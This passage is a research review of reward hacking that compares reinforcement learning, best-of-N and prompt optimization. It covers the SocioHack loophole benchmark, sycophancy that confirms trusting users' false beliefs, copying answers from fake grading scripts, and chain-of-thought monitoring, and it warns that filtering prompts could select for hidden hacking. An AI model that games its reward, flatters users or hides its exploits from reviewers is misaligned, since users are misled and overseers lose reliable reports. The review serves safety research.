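The language model that writes the prompts probably matters more. RATTPO used a recent, capable model and explicitly told it to preserve the prompt's meaning, but plain paraphrases from the same model showed no drift either. Promptist is much older and had already learned habits that suited another reward. Running RATTPO without the instruction would show how much of the difference comes from the instruction and how much from the model's ability.

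RATTPO's tests for hacking were also much less demanding than DNO's. Three of its four rewards compare the picture with the user's prompt, and none is as crude as darkness. With a darkness reward, RATTPO could change the prompt to a white cat in an unlit cellar at midnight. The picture might be almost as black as DNO's, but the drift judge should not flag it, because the cat is still white and the user never mentioned the lighting.

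## What do direct comparisons between the methods show?

A direct comparison gives several methods the same model and the same flawed reward. If the rewards differ, the experiment can't show which method hacks more. Few direct comparisons exist for language models. In one, reinforcement learning found more loopholes than the other methods on some rule systems and fewer on others. In another, an optimized prompt usually described the hack in plain English, while models trained on the same reward often showed no sign of it in their reasoning.

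### Finding loopholes in simulated rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. In each one, a language model receives a role, some regulations and a points table, and has to propose a plan that scores well. The points are the proxy reward. A plan exploits a loophole if it obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose.

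The Historical set has 32 systems based on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed through amendments. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key. The Synthetic set has 20 invented systems with planted loopholes. The Fictional set contains the same 20 systems moved to imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy, with the logic and points unchanged.

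Each round of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, reads the rules, the points table and any amendments so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The first model never sees the list or the rules that govern the consequences.
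3. A plan that violates an amendment earns nothing. Other plans earn more the higher they rank in their group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. A variant of GRPO then updates the weights.
4. Gemini writes an amendment to close each loophole that succeeded, and the amendment joins the next round's prompt.

Ten rounds use 60 plans per rule system. Three other methods had the same budget but did not update the model's weights. Best-of-N sampled all its plans in one pass, without amendments. Iterative prompting gave the model the growing list of amendments. EvoPrompt kept a population of high-scoring plans and had a language model combine and alter them. EvoPrompt was designed to optimize prompts, but Liu and colleagues used it to evolve the plans themselves, so SocioHack doesn't test prompt optimization.

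The main measure is recall, the share of amendments in the answer key for which a method found at least one matching loophole. An LLM judge decided what matched, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The last column below averages over all the rule systems.

| Method | Historical (32) | Synthetic (20) | Fictional (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 56.1% |
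| Evolved plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 54.8% |
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 53.0% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 46.1% |

Liu and colleagues put most weight on the Historical set, where reinforcement learning led best-of-N by 7.5 points. Its plans also matched a known loophole 91% of the time, compared with 84% for best-of-N. But on the Fictional set, best-of-N led by 8.5 points, and over all 72 systems reinforcement learning was barely ahead of the evolved plans.

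The researchers explain that an invented system has one planted weakness, so searching further gains little once a method has found it. That would shrink reinforcement learning's lead, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning fell behind. The Fictional systems have the same logic as the Synthetic ones, yet changing the story raised best-of-N's recall by 16 points and left reinforcement learning's almost unchanged. A ranking that depends this much on the story, or on chance, is weak evidence about the methods in general.

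The closest test of how much training contributed is the comparison between reinforcement learning and iterative prompting, since both used the amendments but only reinforcement learning changed the weights. Reinforcement learning led by 18.4 points on the Historical set, 5.5 on the Synthetic set and 1.2 on the Fictional set.

Even the 18.4 points may not all come from training. If we count only the first loophole each method found in each Historical system, reinforcement learning already led 44.4% to 31.9%. Both methods sample from the same untrained model in the first round, so unless the first loopholes usually came several rounds later, much of the lead probably reflects luck or some other difference in how the researchers ran the two methods.

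(A single loophole can score this high because one plan may combine several tricks. In a system about air fares, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments.)

Recall also counts only the variety of loopholes a method finds. It doesn't measure how often the final model would use one or how much harm that would do. Training's main advantage over selection is that it can make one exploit steadily more common, but SocioHack prevents this by closing each loophole soon after it appears. The best-of-N figure includes loopholes found in any of the 60 plans, whereas a user of best-of-N would receive only the highest-scoring plan.

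Training had one advantage that the table leaves out. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the Historical systems and tested it on the invented ones. Its best checkpoint beat models trained directly on the invented systems by more than 15 points, which would put it ahead of every method in the table. The budgets no longer match, because this model had trained on many other rule systems, and picking the best checkpoint inflates the result. But it suggests that what a model learns from one set of rules can help it exploit another, whereas the other three methods started afresh on each system.

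### Where the 25-fold gap comes from

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a graph in which reinforcement learning scores 25 times as high as iterative prompting. This number, which later papers have often repeated, comes from a single rule system about engagement on social media. Iterative prompting reached at most 720 points in that system, so reinforcement learning must have reached about 18,000.

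Wahi warns, with good reason, against reading this as a general multiplier for reinforcement learning's capacity to hack. The graph compares reinforcement learning with the method that had the lowest overall recall. The scale is also arbitrary, since a plan that makes the simulator predict 25 times as many views earns 25 times as many engagement points. In five longer training runs on other systems, the best scores ranged from 328 to 72,000, mainly because the points tables differ. Measured by recall on the Historical set, the same two methods differ by a factor of 1.4.

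### Why KL anchoring had little effect

Liu and colleagues also tried several safeguards on three of the Historical systems, which cover insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Average recall was 0.70 without a safeguard. With a KL penalty, it was between 0.67 and 0.73 at all five strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.5, and showed no tendency to fall as the penalty increased. The published figures fit an answer key of ten amendments per system, or 30 in total, so each of these results is within one amendment of the result without a safeguard.

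The largest drop, to 0.57, came from lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes the model's plans less varied. In a separate test on all the Historical systems, the researchers multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by up to 20. The first loophole took longer to appear, but recall stayed roughly flat.

This is weak evidence about KL penalties in general. A KL penalty has no effect at the start of training and grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and ten small updates may not move it far enough for the penalty to matter. A penalty of this kind also could not have kept recall low, because the untrained model already found more than half of the Historical loopholes through sampling alone.

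### Which method leaves a readable hack?

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, compared GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites prompts after reading a model's failures, with reinforcement learning. They built three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions, taken from a general-knowledge test called MMLU, come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favors following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
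- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show that some users accept whatever an AI tells them, while others check. The reward favors agreeing with the trusting users and correcting the skeptical ones.
- **Word chains.** The model links words through familiar phrases, as in "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice", and then criticizes its own chain. An LLM grader reads the criticism, so a model that admits a weak link risks losing points for it.

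In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, but GEPA also missed better prompts that existed. It found them when given sample answers from a model already trained on the task, even when the samples left out that model's reasoning.

Although GEPA's prompts earned a lower reward, some of them made the model hack often, so the researchers could compare prompted and trained models that hacked at similar rates. They checked whether the hack was described in the prompted models' system prompts and in the trained models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

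On all three tasks, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking, while trained models mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy task, one optimized prompt told the model to look through the notes, decide whether the user was a skeptic or a believer, and debunk or confirm the idea accordingly. The trained models only sometimes stated in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's claims, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

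The gap may be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Cheating on a programming test usually takes some planning, and they note that a chain of thought often reveals the cheating. The two kinds of text also differ in purpose, since a system prompt has to contain a strategy for every request, while a chain of thought covers one answer and may omit anything the model can do without writing it down.

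An optimized prompt contains the hacking strategy as text, so a developer can try to delete it. The researchers call this prompt sanitization. They had a language model delete the instructions that described hacking and keep the rest. In general, the proxy reward and the hacking rate fell, and the true reward rose. The optimized prompts had also contained useful advice, and most of its benefit survived. There is no comparable way to remove one strategy from trained weights and keep the others.

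Sanitization did not always remove all of the hacking. In a few cases the model that edited the prompt deleted the main description of the hack but left remnants that still encouraged it:

- Examples of answers that used the hack could teach it without any explanation.
- In the hinted questions, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. A line describing the model as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
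- In the sycophancy task, advice to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience.

Hacking was still less common than with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll expect a careful reader could spot such lines, since each optimization run produces only one prompt. They did not test this, and the vocabulary advice looks much like ordinary style advice. They also developed an automatic way to remove instructions that don't add to the reward, which leaves less text to check.

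An optimized prompt can also omit a hack because the model already used it without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction about it. The researchers fixed this by changing the task to require as many objections as possible to each phrase. Reading an optimized prompt therefore shows what the search added, but it can miss exploits that the base model already uses.

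### Faster search and more hacking are different things

Other studies compare prompt optimization with reinforcement learning on ordinary benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA and GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. GEPA averaged 6 points higher over six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer scored attempts. On IFBench, the test of strict output rules, GEPA reached 38.6% after 678 attempts, while GRPO reached 35.9% after 24,000. GRPO did better on AIME, the mathematics competition.

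These results compare how fast the methods search. Counting attempts favors GEPA, because it leaves out the calls to the language model that reads the failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA also receives the evaluator's comments, while GRPO receives only a number. Neither benchmark score comes with an independent check for exploits, so the study can't show which method hacked more. An optimizer that learns faster will presumably also reach a scorer's errors sooner, but its speed doesn't show how much it will then exploit them.

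*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) tests a simpler optimizer than GEPA. It repeatedly revises a single prompt, using a teacher model that reads the results of each attempt. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer attempts, and its advantage grew with stronger teacher models. Some of GEPA's elaborate search therefore seems to make up for weak diagnosis. In interactive games, the two prompt optimizers performed about equally well, and GRPO beat both on some games. The optimized prompts also helped other models when copied word for word, especially models from the same family. A prompt that exploits a scorer might transfer just as easily, but Chang and Chen didn't look for that.

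*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to endorse users' actions about as often as people do. It also reports an attempt to reach this goal by optimizing the prompt with GEPA, where a prompt was rewarded whenever the model's verdict on an action matched a human's. After about 8,000 scored attempts, GEPA had not found a prompt that beat the original.

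A test for reward hacking on that run would have found none, because nothing had changed. The same problem affects any comparison in which one method barely raises the proxy reward. A low rate of hacking is evidence of resistance only if the method also raised that reward by a meaningful amount.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) uses a controlled study to explain why GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning differ. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples answers, keeps those that pass a check and trains the model to imitate them. This is close to selecting outputs and then storing the result in the weights.

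On a curated set of problems, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO draws new samples from the updated model after every step, while ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples only from the original model. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers had fine-tuning resample from its updated model for three rounds, which closed 3.2 points of the gap, or about 30%. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps that GRPO also learns from the answers that fail. When both methods had equal numbers of attempts, GRPO still led by 8.4 points on an easy set of problems and 9.2 on a mixed set, but the researchers added these two comparisons after seeing the test results.

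The study covers one kind of synthetic task and one base model, and it measures ordinary accuracy. The same design with a faulty checker would be more useful here, because it could show how much of the extra hacking from training comes from repeatedly sampling a model that has already started to hack.

### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

No published study appears to have tested all four pressure points on one model with one flawed reward. The closest experiments each compare two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, and Kim, Kim and Park compared steering with training.

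Wahi calculates how three methods compare on the same reward in a made-up system with only five possible outputs. The stand-in for training can reweight the outputs freely according to their scores. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along one fixed direction, up to a set limit. Best-of-N works as usual, with N up to 4,096. The comparison uses two scorers. One overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table gives the true reward that follows from Wahi's numbers. Before optimization, it is 0.31.

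| Method | Errors in rare outputs: peak | Errors in rare outputs: strongest setting | Error in the commonest output: strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (stand-in) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-N | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting (stand-in) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the errors are in rare outputs, the restricted method looks by far the safest, because it can't concentrate on those outputs. The restriction doesn't help if the error is in the most common output, where best-of-N needs only four samples to cut true reward to 0.05. Even this exact calculation doesn't rank the methods fairly, because the "strongest setting" is a different amount of optimization for each one. Real prompts also don't follow such a simple rule.

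A fair experiment would need to hold at least the following equal:

- The base model, the original prompt, the tools and the tasks should be the same, and so should the rate at which the model hacks before optimization. That starting rate can decide whether training makes true reward rise or fall.
- Every method should get the same information. In SocioHack, best-of-N never saw the amendments that the other methods used, and GEPA normally reads comments that GRPO does not.
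- The budget should include every cost, including the model that rewrites prompts and the generations needed afterwards. Training with 24,000 attempts takes fewer generations overall than best-of-8 once users have made about 3,400 requests, so the number of requests has to be part of the comparison.
- Researchers should compare true reward at the same proxy reward as well as at the same budget, and follow it over the whole run. Otherwise a method may look safe only because it optimized less.
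- The same held-out evaluator should grade the outputs that users would actually receive. How often the system hacks and how many different exploits the search discovered need separate figures.
- Each method needs similar effort on its settings, and several runs. One method also can't represent a whole pressure point, as the gap between the two prompt optimizers that Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari compared makes clear.

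The experiment would also need more than one faulty scorer. Some should give wrong scores to outputs that the base model often produces, and others to outputs it almost never produces, because that difference alone changed which method did best in Wahi's example.

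## Does searching only over inputs or text protect against hacking?

Three arguments that searching only over inputs protects against hacking are each partly right, but none of them deals with a scorer that overrates something the model already does. The first is that a frozen model keeps producing the kind of output it learned from its training data, so the optimizer can't easily reach noise or nonsense that happens to score well. The second is that a prompt holds very little information compared with billions of adjustable weights, which leaves less room for an elaborate exploit. The third is that a developer can read a prompt before using it.

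### What a frozen model rules out

Freezing the weights prevents some exploits in practice. In Direct Trajectory Optimization, for example, pulling pictures back towards the denoising network's predictions kept them from filling with noise. But a frozen image generator still produced almost black pictures when Zhai and colleagues optimized its input noise for darkness, even with a penalty on unusual noise.

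With language models, the bigger problem is that many exploits are natural text. An ordinary model can write long answers, agree with a user's mistaken belief, or fill an explanation with terms that a judge scores highly, as Wahi's contract reviewer did. The prompt also changes which outputs are natural, as in the earlier example of an instruction to answer in French. Freezing the model therefore only keeps its outputs typical of whatever prompt the optimizer chooses.

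### How much harm can a small change do?

A more precise version of the argument is that a method can't exploit a scorer much if it stays close to the base model. Wahi derives a limit of this kind. Let the error on one output be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and suppose that all errors lie in a range of width $M$. Let $g(\pi)$ be the average error over the outputs of a system $\pi$. If the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the base model $\pi_0$ is $d$, then

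$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that changing a distribution moves the average of any quantity by at most the width of that quantity's range times the total variation distance (the share of probability that has to move from some outputs to others). Pinsker's inequality then limits that distance to $\sqrt{d/2}$.

In the two-answer model from the start of this report, the scorer's error is 0 for the short answer and 0.3 for the long one, so $M = 0.3$. Going from 20% long answers to 80% is a KL divergence of 0.83 nats. By the formula, the average error can grow by at most 0.19, and it actually grows by 0.18.

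The formula is much less useful for real prompts. At 2 nats its limit reaches $M$, which is the most the average error could ever change, so from there on the formula rules nothing out. Prompts easily move a model further than that. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to guess a hidden prompt from 100 responses to it. For "Describe the star formation process", it guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The outputs of these two prompts were 16.3 nats apart. In the paper's five main examples, the distance between the original prompt and a guess with roughly the same meaning ranged from 12.9 to 19.4 nats. To get any guarantee from Wahi's formula, a developer would have to measure and limit the KL divergence itself, not just the number of words or edits.

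**When one method is provably no worse.** Wahi's second result compares classes of policies, where a policy is one way of responding to every input. If class B contains every policy in class A, the largest average error in B is at least as large as the largest in A, because the policy with the largest error in A is also in B.

This result would make prompting no worse than training in the worst case, provided that training could reproduce every behaviour that a prompt can cause. That is plausible for a large model, but nobody has established it for a particular model and training method. The result also doesn't predict which policies a search will find, so a prompt optimizer may find an exploit that training misses. It also can't be used to rank prompting against best-of-N unless one of the two classes contains the other. That condition may not hold, because a prompt can make a response far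 more than N times as common, which best-of-N can't do, and there may be no prompt that reproduces best-of-N's choices.

**A nearer class can be easier to exploit.** When neither class contains the other, distance alone can't rank the methods. Wahi shows this with three equally likely, worthless outputs. The scorer gives the second output 1 point and the others 0. Each class contains the base policy and one alternative.

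| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | KL from base (nats) | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.333 |
| Alternative in class A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Alternative in class B | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Class A reaches about 20 times as far from the base as Class B, but its alternative moves away from the overrated output, so an optimizer would stay at the base. Class B allows only a tiny change, but that change raises the score without improving quality.

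How far a reward moves a model from its normal behaviour can still be a useful warning sign of hacking. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a reward for correctness combined with a second reward, such as one for short answers. When the two rewards counted equally, correctness often collapsed. One model learned to answer a remainder problem with just a number, which was wrong. The researchers then briefly trained a model on each reward alone and trusted the reward that changed the model least. This method chose correctness in every setting they tested, across several model sizes and in both mathematics and programming. They attribute this to shortcuts such as bare guesses being far from the model's normal behaviour. The test would be less reliable if the model already took the shortcut often, because exploiting the reward would then require only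 a small change.

### Rare errors and common errors

Wahi's five-output example from the previous section shows the same problem with a range of prompts. It models prompting by multiplying each output's probability by $e^{tf}$ and rescaling. The five values of $f$ are −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the optimizer may choose any strength $t$ between −2 and 2. Every possible prompt therefore shifts probability up or down the same list. The last two columns are calculated from these numbers, with $t$ set to 2 or −2, whichever each scorer favors.

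| Output | Base probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B | Probability after optimizing for A | Probability after optimizing for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 46.8% | 0.5% |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 27.8% | under 0.1% |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10.8% | under 0.1% |

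Scorer A overrates d and e, which are rare. Optimizing for it also makes the good output c much more common, and true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.60. Scorer B overrates a, the most common output. Optimizing for it raises the proxy reward from 0.75 to 0.87 and cuts true reward to 0.04. The harmful change is also much smaller, at 0.44 nats compared with 1.22.

Even with scorer A, the prompted system's protection comes from the limit on $t$, not from the restriction to one direction. Prompting looked safest in the earlier comparison because this limit stopped it at a proxy reward of 0.79, while the other methods went on to higher proxy rewards. At that proxy reward, prompting has a true reward of only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for best-of-9 and about 0.67 for the stand-in for training, so stopping those two methods there would have protected them at least as well. If the limit on $t$ were 5 instead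 of 2, prompting would end with a true reward of 0.29, below the starting level.

### Does it help that there are only finitely many prompts?

A length limit leaves the optimizer a finite number of prompts, and Skalse and colleagues prove that finite sets of policies differ from continuous ones. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower true reward. Almost no useful proxy is unhackable over all randomized policies. But for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

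In one of their examples, a robot can clean three rooms of equal value: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, it has eight policies, and switching between them can't raise the proxy while lowering true reward. The proxy rises only if the robot cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, and that gain is at least as large as the most it can lose in exchange, which is the value of the kitchen.

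Randomness removes this protection. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and always cleans the attic, the proxy rises from 0.5 to 1 while the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.

The proof for finite sets starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into one that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. With finitely many policies, the first pair to change becomes tied before any pair reverses, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy. In a continuous set, such as all randomized policies, some pair reverses as soon as the ranking begins to change.

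The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but a developer has no reason to think that their own scorer is safe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens, and the guarantee no longer holds if the scorer ranks even one pair of them in the wrong order. Finiteness is also no reason to think that prompts are safer than weights. Computers store each weight with limited precision, so a model has only finitely many possible weight settings, and the theorem applies to those too.

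### How much information does a prompt hold?

A free choice among 50,000 tokens carries $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, so a 100-token prompt can hold at most about 1,080 nats, or 195 bytes. Natural language holds much less, because earlier words make later ones partly predictable. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) measured the probability of several prompts under a language model that had been prompted to produce instructions for detecting hate speech. A 30-word question about whether a statement expresses hatred towards a group came to 83 nats, or 2.8 nats per word. At that rate, 100 tokens of natural text, or about 75 words, hold roughly 200 nats, or 300 bits.

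Three hundred bits is more than enough to specify an exploit, since picking one from a list of a million takes only 20 bits. The prompt doesn't need to contain instructions on how to pad an answer or write legal jargon, because the model's weights already encode how to do both.

Training can also improve a model's accuracy while changing very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits, in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model then reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The study measured accuracy and didn't look for hacking. Still, if 208 bits can bring out that much skill, a small information budget is weak protection against an exploit the model can already carry out.

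*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves two limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. First, for any model, there are long answers that no short prompt can reliably produce, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. Second, a prompt's average effect per token shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes much longer than the prompt.

That second result doesn't establish protection, because a large change in behaviour can have a tiny average effect per token. For example, the instruction to answer in French shifts the outputs by about 13.8 nats. Most of that shift comes in the first few words, since a reply that starts in French usually continues in French. Over a 1,000-token reply, the total shift averages only 0.014 nats per token.

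Very long prompts have a different weakness. According to Yu and colleagues' theorem, if a long enough prompt makes an answer likely for one query, it makes that answer almost as likely for any other query with the same length and last token. Some faulty judges accept stock answers that ignore the question, such as a lone "{" given as the solution to a math problem.

The paper also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This gives little protection against hacking, because an optimizer can hack a score with any prompt that improves on the current one.

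### Guarantees about new inputs

Limited information does protect against overfitting, and PAC-Bayes bounds make this precise. Before seeing the examples, a developer assigns a probability $P(\theta)$ to every possible prompt $\theta$. For a random sample of $n$ examples, the following then holds for every prompt at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error on new inputs} \le \text{error on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\theta) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

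A prompt chosen in advance would probably do about as well on new inputs as on the sample. A search through many prompts is more likely to find one that did well by luck, so the allowance for luck has to grow with the number of prompts considered. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the prior over prompts, $P(\theta)$, so natural prompts need a smaller allowance than strange ones.

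With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is 0.33 for a natural prompt of 200 nats. If every 100-token string were equally likely in advance, the allowance would be 0.74. With 10,000 examples, the natural prompt's allowance falls to 0.10.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short descriptions. On the ImageNet dataset, handwritten descriptions misclassified 25.6% of new images, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. The guarantee assumes that CLIP's own training data did not include the examples, which they couldn't check. They also searched for descriptions after giving some of the training images random labels. As they randomized more labels, accuracy fell on both the training images and new ones, so the search was not finding short descriptions that fit the random labels.

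Both error rates in the bound come from the same scorer. If an "error" means that a faulty judge rejected the output, the bound guarantees only that the judge will reject new outputs about as rarely as it rejected the old ones. If a prompt exploits the judge, the bound therefore guarantees that the exploit will keep working. The guarantee is strongest for simple exploits, such as a short, natural instruction to use certain terms, because the language model assigns them a high probability.

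The experiment with random labels shows that a short prompt can exploit a judge's scoring errors when they follow a pattern. One instruction is enough if the judge overrates the same phrase everywhere, but if it makes a different, unrelated mistake on each example, the prompt would need separate information about each one.

With few examples, the bounds become loose, though a preference for natural prompts may still help. Madras and colleagues used an optimizer to write hate-speech prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced the 30-word question above, which had an error of 8.7% in training and 14.1% on the test. Optimizing the bound produced a simpler prompt, "Is this hate speech?", which had an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test. The bound guaranteed only that the error would stay below 46.8%, and the comparison covers one dataset.

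### Overfitting and exploiting a scorer are different failures

Optimized system prompts can be far longer than 100 tokens. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran GEPA on the two prompts of an agent that searches for sources and writes a report with citations. Language models judged whether the sources supported the report's claims. GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the final test used 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither set.

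The winning pair of prompts had 3,611 words, up from 1,069. Nearly half of those words were facts copied from the training questions, including their answers. At 2.8 nats per word, the pair would hold about 10,000 nats, far too many for a useful PAC-Bayes guarantee from 24 tasks.

The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best of seven candidates on only 24 tasks with a noisy judge, which is the same winner's curse that affects best-of-N. The copied answers don't explain it, because they earned no extra reward even on the training questions they came from, and the validation tasks covered other topics. A reviewer reading these prompts would probably have objected to the copied answers, even though they had no measurable effect on the score.

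The paper classes the copying of answers as a form of reward hacking. Separating overfitting from exploiting a scorer is more useful because, as Wahi points out, they need different tests. An overfitted prompt's gain shrinks on new inputs even with the same scorer, while the gain of a prompt that exploits the scorer shrinks under a more accurate scorer even on the same inputs. Lumer and colleagues ran both tests. The gain persisted with a judge from a different model family, which is good evidence against a quirk of one judge but not against a bias that both judges share.

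In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues gave the optimizer one overall number instead of detailed feedback on each aspect of the citations. The resulting prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompts. The researchers ran each version only twice, but the result is a reason not to assume that giving an optimizer less information makes it safer.

### Does readability come from the text or from whatever writes it?

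People can check a prompt only if it makes sense, and searching over text doesn't ensure that. *RLPrompt* (2022) reports that the best optimized prompts were often gibberish. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a text was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Deleting words from a sensible prompt can also improve a model's performance. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) cut a standard instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". This raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

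Melamed and colleagues found garbled prompts, which they call evil twins, that produce outputs similar to those of ordinary prompts. The twin of a prompt about star formation mixes the word "stars" with fragments of several languages. Its outputs were 4.4 nats from the original's, compared with 16.3 nats for GPT-4's readable guess at the prompt. Across 100 prompts, the twin matched the original more closely than GPT-4's guess did 92% of the time.

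The twins also worked on models other than the one Melamed and colleagues used to find them. GPT-4 judged that Gemini Pro answered 75 of the 100 twins faithfully and Claude 3 Haiku answered 36. Newer models may respond differently, but the results show that an unreadable prompt made of ordinary tokens can control a model. GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them.

A fluent prompt can still have an effect that readers wouldn't guess from its text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write readable system prompts that didn't mention the task, and kept those that best produced a chosen behaviour. One such behaviour was picking option A on every multiple-choice question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, prompts built around the theme of coming first made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with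 92.2% for a direct command to always pick the first answer.

When the target was to answer math problems with prime numbers, the indirect prompts succeeded 15% of the time with the same model, compared with 66% for a direct command. Most of the prompts also failed when used with other models or benchmarks.

Batorski and colleagues then tried gibberish prompts that kept only a few readable words about the answer format. On GPQA, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, about as high as the fluent prompts did (54.4%), though the format instructions may explain much of that gain. Gibberish was much less effective than coherent language at steering the model towards a useless answer, and the model chose option A only 56.7% of the time. Having a language model write the prompt therefore made this behaviour easier to produce.

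The instructions given to the model that writes the prompts seem to matter more than its fluency. Batorski and colleagues told their language model to keep the task out of the prompt. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, where nothing rewarded concealment, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it openly. That openness could disappear if developers rejected every prompt that described a hack and kept searching, because they would be selecting for prompts that cause hacking without describing it. Neither study tested how quickly that would happen.

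## Which safeguards work where, and what happens when methods are combined?

Safeguards against reward hacking either limit how far the optimizer can move the system or add information about quality that the score lacks. Most have some version for training, best-of-N and prompt optimization, but a safeguard that works for one method may have only a loose analogue in another. Wahi maps these correspondences and marks which rest on published results and which are proposals. The table makes a similar distinction for the main safeguards.

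| Safeguard | What it limits or reveals | Measured effect | Untested extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How far outputs move from the base model's | Slows hacking in training; evidence that it prevents hacking is mixed | Limiting the KL divergence caused by an optimized prompt |
| Cap on N | KL divergence, through a formula | Avoids later losses if someone knows where true reward peaks | Capping the rounds of a prompt search for the same purpose |
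| Cap on prompt edits | The amount of new text | None on hacking | Treating the cap as a KL penalty for prompts |
| Several scorers | Errors that the scorers don't share | Reduces hacking in best-of-N and training without ending it | Protecting a long prompt search |
| Held-out evaluator | Gains that another measure doesn't confirm | Exposes hacking at all four pressure points | Certifying quality when the evaluator is itself a model |
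| Canary items | Access to hidden answers | One production system uses them; no known detection rate | Monitoring trained models and best-of-N |
| Prompt review | Instructions that describe a hack or contain answers | Deleting such instructions usually reduces hacking | Relying on human reviewers to find them |

### What do the limits actually limit?

A KL penalty and a cap on N both limit behaviour directly, but the guarantee from a cap on N soon becomes too weak to be useful as N increases. Under Wahi's bound, the average scoring error can grow by at most 56% of its full range with best-of-4, and by the full range from N = 20.

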